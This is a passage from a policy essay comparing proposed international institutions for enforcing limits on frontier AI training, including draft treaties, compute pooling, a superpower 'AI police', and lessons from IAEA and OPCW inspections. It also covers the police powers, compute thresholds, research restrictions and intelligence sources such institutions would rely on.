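Both drafts allow any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to take Protective Actions without waiting for a recommendation, provided they are a last resort and proportionate to the threat. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. A member could therefore launch an air strike without the council's prior approval, even though an inspection requires it. The drafts allow this because a council might deliberate until it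 was too late. But this lets a single government make the most dangerous decision, and that government may be frightened, badly informed or looking for a pretext to attack.

Two other provisions widen this freedom. Under both drafts, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If the company in the warehouse were training an oversized model for drug discovery and had never applied for an exemption, A could still cite the run as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, although A would have to show that force was necessary. Under the treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a state may withdraw on a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

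Both drafts provide for a review after a strike, but the protection it offers differs. In the ISIA, a majority of the council could find that the strike had been unnecessary and call for sanctions against the state responsible. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

### Pooling the chips, or pooling the decision to use force

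Under a 2026 proposal, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. This change in who holds the chips would reduce the need for inspections. The IOCCR's decision-making would at first follow the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s.

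In this design, both the organisation and its members could halt AI work. The organisation would cut off access to the chips and models it controls. Members would have a graduated series of measures, starting with off-switches that several states operate together and ending, in extreme cases, with intervention by one state alone, an idea borrowed from MAIM. Both would also monitor AI development, including work outside the shared facilities. This duplication is meant to prevent anyone, including the organisation, from using control of the chips to dominate everyone else.

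Letting every member halt a project is a real advantage over giving that power to a single authority, but it is also open to misuse. A government that was falling behind might halt a project because it benefited a rival, while claiming that it was dangerous. The design works best inside the organisation's own facilities, where the problem is easiest, because the organisation would need nobody's permission to inspect them or turn the machines off. The warehouse in B is outside those facilities, and if B's government would not act, the organisation would have to depend on the same national spies and armed forces as the treaties do.

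The IOCCR's supporters hope that countries without a leading AI industry, such as France and the United Kingdom, will start it as a coalition open to all. These countries would press more powerful states to join by announcing in advance what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. They would therefore be making threats before the institution meant to keep such threats orderly was in place.

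The historian Michael Bess favours a gradual path to collective security, in which states undertake to act together against any state that breaks certain fundamental rules. National governments still supply the soldiers, but they are supposed to decide jointly when to use them. Applied to AI, this would address the main weakness of Protective Actions, which leave the decision to whichever government feels most threatened. However, joint decisions take longer, and the trust they require takes time to build. Many of the other designs are gradual too. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, and Scher and colleagues describe stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. All of these gradual designs depend on dangerous AI not arriving before their later stages are in place.

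### A superpower's AI police

The most coercive design requires no agreement between states. Turchin describes an "AI police", a worldwide surveillance system that could predict and stop attempts to build dangerous AI. He expects the secret service of a nuclear superpower would create it, most probably the US National Security Agency or a Chinese government body.

The system would run on narrow AI, which performs well only within a limited range of tasks. A superintelligence might be very good at preventing other superintelligences, but someone would first have to make it safe, which is the problem the police are meant to postpone. A narrow system would get its power from huge quantities of data and the government's other resources rather than from general intelligence.

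Turchin's plan has two steps. First, the secret service would use narrow AI to give its country a decisive advantage over every other state. It might break their codes, locate their nuclear weapons, or work out how to win a nuclear war with little damage to its own side. War might not be necessary if rivals accepted inspections, although he thinks the superpower might have to demonstrate that it could disarm them. Second, the secret service would extend surveillance to everyone capable of building a forbidden AI, and use force against those who tried.

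One government would therefore gather the information, enter B's warehouse, punish the offenders and decide when to do each, all without consulting B. This makes the design quick and consistent, and avoids the vetoes that could paralyse a council. It also leaves that government in charge of any safeguards against its own abuses.

Turchin calls the solution dangerous but realistic. It is clearly dangerous, but even his own account gives reason to doubt that it is realistic. He thinks the advantage might last no more than a year, so the superpower would have to impose a global system quickly. It might also be unable to tell whether it had the advantage, because rivals can conceal or exaggerate their strength. The Soviet Union exaggerated its strength in 1947, when it hinted that it already knew the secret of the atomic bomb. A government that overestimated its lead could start a nuclear war.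 A rival that saw the first step coming would have a strong reason to strike before it was complete.

### How often the powers come together

The table shows which powers each proposed body could use without asking a national government to act.

| Design | Police powers | Intelligence powers | Military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | No; monitors firms only if their state asks | No | No |
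| International Artificial Intelligence Agency (Chesterman) | No; states enforce the rules | No; shares information | No; Security Council in an emergency |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | No; inspects sites that states open | No | No |
| Coalition Technical Body (Scher and colleagues) | No; can order a pause in monitored training | Very limited; may track researchers' employment | No; any member may use force |
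| ISIA (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | No; can order a pause in monitored training | Limited; may track researchers' employment and whereabouts | No; any member may use force |
| IOCCR | No; can cut off the chips and models it controls | Possibly; monitors outside projects alongside its members | No; members may intervene |
| AI police (Turchin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the seven designs combines police, intelligence and military powers, and it serves a single superpower rather than being an international agency. None of the other six bodies could arrest suspects, enter buildings by force or send soldiers. At most, they do a small amount of intelligence work, such as tracking where AI researchers are employed.

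The two draft treaties include police, intelligence and military powers, but give them to national governments. The agency collects what those governments find and judges the result of any use of force afterwards. The international bodies are closer to inspectorates than to control offices, and most would depend on states to act on their findings.

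## What nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors can and cannot do

Two international inspectorates, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), already work in much the way most of these designs describe. The OPCW checks that its members keep no chemical weapons. Both inspectorates depend on governments to let their inspectors in.

### How the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material

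Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the technical measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material has not gone into bombs. According to a tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit, each state first measures the nuclear material it receives, produces, ships or loses, and declares its holdings and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the declarations by counting and sampling the material and comparing each building with its declared design. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras and other instruments record movements.

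How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon. IAEA training slides give a goal of detecting a diversion within one month for material that could go almost directly into a bomb, such as highly enriched uranium. The goal is three months if such material is still in spent reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or similar processing.

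The IAEA usually gives notice of routine inspections. The standard agreement, quoted in teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires at least 24 hours' notice for some visits and a week for others, though the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not delay them.

These methods are good at catching a government that removes material from a declared site, but much weaker against one that builds a secret site. Iraq's hidden weapons programme exposed this weakness in 1991, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, usually at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic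 particles of uranium, which are very hard to clean away. The EU said in 2026 that the protocol was indispensable for assurance that a state has no undeclared material. But accepting it is voluntary. More than 140 states have a protocol in force. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

If the IAEA still lacks the information it needs, it can request a special inspection, even at an undeclared site. It has rarely done so. North Korea refused one in 1993, and the inspectors had no way to get in.

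The IAEA's inspection system is small. In 2024 the agency carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, a little over two per location. It had about 275 inspectors in 2018. It employs roughly 2,500 people in total and has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to safeguards. By comparison, the missing chips in the warehouse case cost about $125 million.

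### When a state stops cooperating

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it must call on the state to correct the breach and report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The IAEA can also suspend its own assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. A government that no longer wants the IAEA's help loses little from these penalties. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. By 2022 there had been six cases of non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

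Iran is the most recent case. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the IAEA had investigated for years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The Board needed a separate resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council, and did not pass it until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding.

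When the Board referred Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose the referral. Eight days after the Board's vote, the two countries vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the council's 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

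The IAEA has lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but cannot check. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the day after Iran declared it.

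Iran has told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The bombing of Iran makes this an unusual test of inspections, but the IAEA would have had no more power to enter if Iran had shut inspectors out for another reason.

### Chemical weapons inspections

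The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same ban to all 193 members, including the great powers. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023.

Most of the OPCW's routine work now concerns industry. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that many of the ingredients and much of the equipment for chemical weapons also have civilian uses. One ingredient of mustard gas, for example, is also used in ink. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are, and members declare the plants that make or use significant amounts of them. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, and the OPCW visits roughly 200 a year, concentrating on the riskier ones. It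 gives 48 hours' notice to plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals and five days' notice to most others. It has about 500 staff, around 100 of them inspectors, and an annual budget of €80–90 million.

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must give some access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

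No member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not call for challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. For AI, they propose that an anomaly in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This might well lead to more inspections, but the suspected state could still refuse to let inspectors in, and states would tolerate an automatic system only if it raised few false alarms.

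The OPCW's hardest case was Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint OPCW-UN mission removed all of them from the country within nine months, during a civil war, but it covered only what Syria had declared. Chemical attacks continued, and the government repeatedly amended its declaration as inspectors found gaps. It was only after President Assad fell in December 2024 that a new government invited the OPCW to look for whatever remained.

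At first, OPCW investigators in Syria could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The Security Council created a separate body to identify those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its investigators have since attributed attacks to Assad's forces and to the Islamic State group. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

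The 2018 vote is a useful precedent for an AI inspectorate because it suggests that members can give an agency the power to name an offender over a great power's objections, provided its founding treaty lets a majority decide. But the vote did not give the OPCW the power to punish. Like the IAEA, the OPCW can investigate, publish its findings, restrict a member's rights and refer a grave case to the UN. Neither agency can arrest a suspect, enter a site by force or destroy a weapon against its owner's will.

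### Whether an "IAEA for AI" makes sense

Belfield, who favours an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, answers three common objections. One is that states agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that government tests of new models will show how large the risks are. Far more evidence has emerged since he wrote this in 2024, including the incidents of July 2026, but it has not been enough to make states take up a treaty in the UN talks. Agreement need not be complete at the start, though, since the IAEA opened eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

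The next objection is that AI is intangible software, which inspectors can't weigh as they can uranium. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for its training, which needs expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. He compares a training run to enriching uranium, a physical process that outsiders can monitor. His reply is convincing for the largest projects. He expected a frontier run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts if past trends continued, as much as a city of a million people. But the suspected run in B's warehouse would draw less than a thousandth of that and still break the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

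Critics also say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that, according to most assessments, it has built consensus on safeguards, promoted nuclear energy and detected non-compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the nuclear system the most successful model available, but acknowledge that it has trouble with enforcement. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The world has so far survived that failure, but anyone who thinks that a single AI system could permanently end human control would have to regard one such failure as too many. They would therefore have reason to want something stronger than the IAEA, despite its fairly good record.

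*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the most systematic treatment of these arguments, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. They add to Belfield's objections that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Many conclude against copying any single existing institution.

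Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. She finds that researchers use it for purposes that do not require AI to resemble uranium. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they give little support to the claim that nuclear-style inspections would work on AI. Her method may also make the comparison look more useful than it is. She included only works that engage with nuclear cases or theories and make recommendations from them, and researchers who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write such works.

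### What chips have in common with uranium

Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in time. That depends on how many useful properties chips share with nuclear material.

| What helps nuclear inspectors | Do AI chips share it? |
|---|---|
| Weapons material is hard to make, and few suppliers sell the equipment | Yes, and the supply chain is even more concentrated |
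| Inspectors can measure it and compare the total with a declaration | Largely; chips are easy to count, but there are millions of them |
| It leaves physical traces | Hardly; chips use power and give off heat, as other computers do |
| Its composition hints at its purpose | No; the same chip can serve permitted and forbidden work |
| Turning it into a weapon takes time | Partly; a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within days |
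| A bomb cannot be copied | No; anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them |

The best argument for inspecting chips is that their supply chain is so concentrated. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. An agency could register chips as they left the factory, before anyone could hide them. It would need to start early, because unregistered chips are much harder to find. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose such a register, warn that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry. Chips are also not radioactive, so while a swab can reveal that someone once handled enriched uranium in a room, no comparable test would show that someone had trained a model in a warehouse that has since been emptied.

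Inspectors would also have to judge what the chips were being used for. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is suspicious in itself because it has few civilian uses. By contrast, Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the example of a single cluster that trains both medical models and cyberweapons. A compute threshold avoids part of this problem because it applies whatever the run is for, but inspectors would still need enough expertise to tell whether a developer had disguised one large run as many small ones. Hiring people with that expertise would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

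Monthly inspections, which the IAEA uses for its most dangerous material, would also be too infrequent. Between visits, 4,000 chips in the warehouse could perform about five times the limit of 10²⁴ operations. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely mainly on continuous monitoring, as in Belfield's design. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found that international agencies already use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But cameras and sensors can watch only declared sites, and B's warehouse is undeclared.

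The OPCW's rules for challenge inspections come closest to meeting the need. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours to arrange access, inspectors could be inside the warehouse after five days, just before a run that began on the day of the request would pass the limit. But the rules let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still take samples from the pipes in a chemical plant, but they might have no way to tell what the machines in a data centre had been doing.

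## Police powers over chips, companies and researchers

If the warehouse staff had logged off the machines before a visit, a treaty inspector could only report it. A police officer with a warrant could seize the machines and question the engineers, and anyone who wiped a disk to obstruct the search would probably be committing another crime. The officer can do this because the law binds the owner without the owner's consent, whereas the inspector depends on the consent of the state.

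That authority normally stops at the border. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule of international law permits it. States may still pass laws about what people do abroad. Country A could make it a crime to train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere in the world, and its courts could issue a warrant for the directors of a company in Country B that did so, but its officers could not serve the warrant there. States object to breaches of this rule even when the suspect is accused of atrocities. After Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council declared that such acts could endanger international peace if repeated, and asked Israel to make reparation.

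The lawful course is for A to ask B to search the building or hand over the suspects. B will usually check that the conduct is also a crime under its own law, and many states refuse to extradite their citizens. Requests are also slow. The suspected run needs about a week to pass the limit, but a review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average.

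### What international police bodies can do

INTERPOL, with 196 member countries, is the nearest thing to a world police organisation, but it does not make arrests. It runs shared databases and circulates notices. The best known, the red notice, is a request to police worldwide to find a person and hold them pending extradition. Each member decides what weight to give it. In some countries a red notice is enough for an arrest, while in the United States it is not.

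Governments have used these notices to pursue opponents. In 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and received refugee status in Australia, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. INTERPOL's rules forbid a notice against a refugee at the request of the country he fled. INTERPOL withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held al-Araibi for more than two months. Governments could abuse a notice for "forbidden AI research" in the same way, and they might be more tempted to if the wanted person were a rival's best engineer. INTERPOL's constitution also bars it from political or military matters, so it would have good reason to stay out if the warehouse belongs to B's army.

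Europol, the European Union's police agency, supports national forces with analysis and coordination. The EU's treaties reserve coercive measures for national authorities, so Europol's staff cannot make arrests. It can still be effective. In 2020 it helped French and Dutch investigators break into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, which had led to more than 6,500 arrests across many countries by 2023. The operation depended on the network's servers being in France, where French police could lawfully access them.

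The European Public Prosecutor's Office goes further. Since 2021 it has investigated fraud against the EU's budget on its own initiative. Its prosecutors work inside the participating countries, direct the national police and bring cases in national courts. An AI office built this way could have a prosecutor in B with the legal right to send B's officers into the warehouse. This is probably the most realistic model for international police powers over AI. But it grew out of decades of shared law among states that already accept a common court, and there is no sign of anything similar between the United States and China.

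The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin with ceremony in September 2024, although the court had issued a warrant for his arrest. Six months later, Philippine police arrested their country's former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague within a day. The court had the same powers in both cases, but only the Philippine government wanted to make the arrest.

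In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, and it could not apply the new crime to nationals of a member state that rejected the amendment creating it. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

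A's options for dealing with the undeclared data centre therefore depend on B's involvement. If the company has deceived B's officials, A can pass on its evidence and B's police could be inside the same day, much sooner than inspectors under any of the draft treaties. If B's officials know about the project and tolerate it, A can act only against people and property that leave B. It could seize the next shipment of chips at one of its own ports, or have a friendly country arrest a director at the airport. Such arrests can provoke retaliation. When Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese firm Huawei, at American request in December 2018, China detained two Canadians within days and held them for nearly three years. If the project is B's own, the police who could enter the warehouse work for the government that runs it.

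### What there would be to police

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves arrests and prosecutions to its members, but its rules indicate the likely offences.

| Subject | Rule in the draft | Conduct that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility | Linking 24 chips in an office |
| Data centres | Members register their large clusters within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips | Moving a rack to another building overnight |
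| New training runs | Approval needed above 10²² FLOP; banned above 10²⁴ | Running the warehouse project |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Heavily upgrading a downloaded model |
| Research | An international body lists what is banned or needs monitoring | Publishing a banned training method |

The separate limit on further training exists because it is too late to ban many large models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A government can still try to prevent people from making these models much more capable. Later training can improve a model substantially. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results from their first stage of training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, but scored 130,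 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities.

Chips suit ordinary police work better than companies or researchers do, because they are goods with serial numbers, sellers and a price, and police and customs officers have long experience with contraband. Scher and colleagues propose that officers go through distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and run stings in which they pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Each country would run stings only on its own territory, because undercover work abroad would infringe the other state's sovereignty. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require sellers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and would punish evasion with seizures and fines. Police would start with a large backlog, since Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million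 H100s into China.

Domestic police matter most for smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about one of 1,000, and expect anything under 100 to be hard to find. The 4,000 chips in the warehouse fall in the uncertain range.

A developer might also avoid using a warehouse. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that better distributed training methods could let someone spread one large run over many small clusters, each legal by itself. Matching the warehouse would take 250 sites with 16 chips each. The draft already bans linking chips to evade the limit, so the difficulty would be detecting violations. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection by the providers.

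### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Exceeding a compute threshold would be a fairly clear-cut offence. A court can establish how many operations a training run used, much as it can establish a car's speed, without deciding whether the model was dangerous. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

Suppose someone trains a model on 16 chips, the most the draft allows outside a monitored facility. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of it, the 16 chips perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is long enough to deter most people. But if algorithms become six times as efficient every year, then after two years a model of the same capability needs only one thirty-sixth of the operations, and the same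 chips can train it in about 50 days.

Scher and colleagues are less cautious about the hardware. They assume 50 per cent use and a lower-precision number format that makes an H100 about twice as fast, so their 16 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. Two years of sixfold annual progress would cut that time to 20 days.

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates efficiency by comparing models across many tests. Other estimates vary enormously. Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the choice changes the example completely:

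| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time on 16 chips after one year | After two years | When 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.6 years | 17 months | After 7.3 years |
| 3-fold | 20 months | 200 days | After 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 10 months | 50 days | After 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 30 days | 12 hours | After 1.1 years |

The last column matters to the police because training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Once the figure in that column falls below this threshold, a person with 16 chips could train a model as capable as those the agreement was meant to forbid, without breaking its limits on chips or training.

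Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress of this kind is fast. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and credited better algorithms. The disclosure supports the direction of the argument more than the sixfold figure, since it shows that outsiders had overestimated the compute but does not give a yearly rate. It also exposes a weakness in California's AI safety law, which uses 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that relying on this figure alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

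However, progress at the frontier may not help someone with 16 chips as much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and pay off only in large ones. The 1.9-fold row in the table fits this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published model designs and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Their experiment left out the companies' secret methods and all training after pretraining, so it probably understates what a skilled team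 could do. Even so, the sixfold figure looks more like a possibility the office could reasonably plan for than what every small group would achieve.

Kaplan's figures prompted a forum user, backslashN (2026), to ask in *backslashN's Shortform* whether agreements based on monitoring compute were already close to failing. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods. That run would take nearly 500 years on 16 chips. For the same chips to finish it in 50 days, efficiency would have to improve sixfold a year for four and a half years, or threefold a year for seven and a half. Both periods are short for an agreement that its supporters want to last for decades.

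### From policing chips to policing ideas

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a new model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. They cite the European Commission, which can already update the figures in the AI Act without a new law. To give the same protection after a year of threefold progress, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, to five chips. If progress were sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall below three chips in the first year and below one in the second. Police would soon have to register gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

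Their proposal therefore restricts research on algorithms, which would let governments leave small clusters alone. Another reason to restrict this research is that algorithms can improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, and an office would have little warning of the next such advance. Barnett, who works at the same institute, thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

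The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover distributed training, the design of faster AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay unrestricted. The draft would bar members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing work on banned topics. Each country's enforcement agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted subjects.

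Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend the ones they propose only as necessary. US law has precedents for such restrictions. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, unless the government releases it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets government agencies forbid an inventor to disclose or use an invention.

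The precedents for suppressing technical information are weak. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy doctrine is compatible with free speech. Until 1996 the United States also treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Programmers spread it around the world anyway, and it now protects everyday online shopping and banking. If officials had managed to suppress it, the public would have lost those benefits and might never have known they were possible.

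Restricting AI research would probably cause a similar loss. A method that halves the cost of training a dangerous model also halves the cost of training a useful one, and researchers trying to make AI safe need to understand how capable systems learn. Free inquiry also lets outsiders check the censors. If only officials and approved researchers may study which algorithms are dangerous, few other people will be able to point out when the office bans too many.

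The list also raises a problem of criminal law. People should be able to know in advance what is a crime, but researchers planning a project would find it hard to tell whether it will "significantly increase model capabilities". Because the technical body's Director-General could change the restrictions immediately in an emergency, a doctoral student might finish a lawful experiment on Monday and could be prosecuted for repeating it on Tuesday. The draft does help honest researchers by providing a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. A fair law would also require warnings before penalties, and proof that the person knew the work was banned.

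Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic that police could enforce such a ban, because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggest that only hundreds are critical. Most researchers want a legal career, and a ban on publishing and funding would remove much of the reward for breaking the law. A government could also pay researchers to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists. This plan is plausible for research that needs a large team.

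Smaller efforts would be much harder to catch. The experiments by Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, which is about 26 minutes' work for 16 chips and a thousandth of the amount that requires permission. Davidson's point helps the police here, since a method that helps only in large runs has to be tested in large runs, where inspectors might see it. But much of the progress that Patel and Han measured came from better data, and officers would struggle to tell forbidden work from routine dataset cleaning. The draft would let inspectors reject unapproved data methods in any run above 10²² FLOP, but they would not be checking smaller runs.

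Barnett notes that interviews and tracking would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, and that a government unwilling to open its military data centres would probably not open a classified research programme either. A ban that drove the best researchers into such a programme could make the danger worse.

The count of 5,000 people may go out of date as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Police can interview a researcher, check where she works and threaten her with prison. If an AI agent does the research, they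 would have to examine what permitted models are doing on permitted chips, but the draft lets small clusters run those models without monitoring.

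## Intelligence powers and the risk of error

No court should let police search the warehouse in B without some evidence of what is inside, and a treaty council would want evidence before ordering an inspection. The office would need to know where AI chips are, who controls them, whether they are training a model or running one, and how large any training run is. It would also need to know who is doing forbidden research and whether a government is behind it.

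### Where the information would come from

| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by states and firms | Where most chips are and what they do | A cheat leaves out the secret site |
| Sales and customs records | Who bought chips and cooling equipment | Buyers can resell or smuggle them |
| Satellite images | Construction and large cooling plants | Small sites look like other buildings |
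| Electricity data | Heavy loads that run day and night | The utility has to cooperate |
| Interviews | What researchers and technicians work on | People can lie or refuse to talk |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the reasons for them | Some are mistaken or have a grudge |
| Secret collection | Plans and messages that nobody would volunteer | Outsiders can rarely check it |

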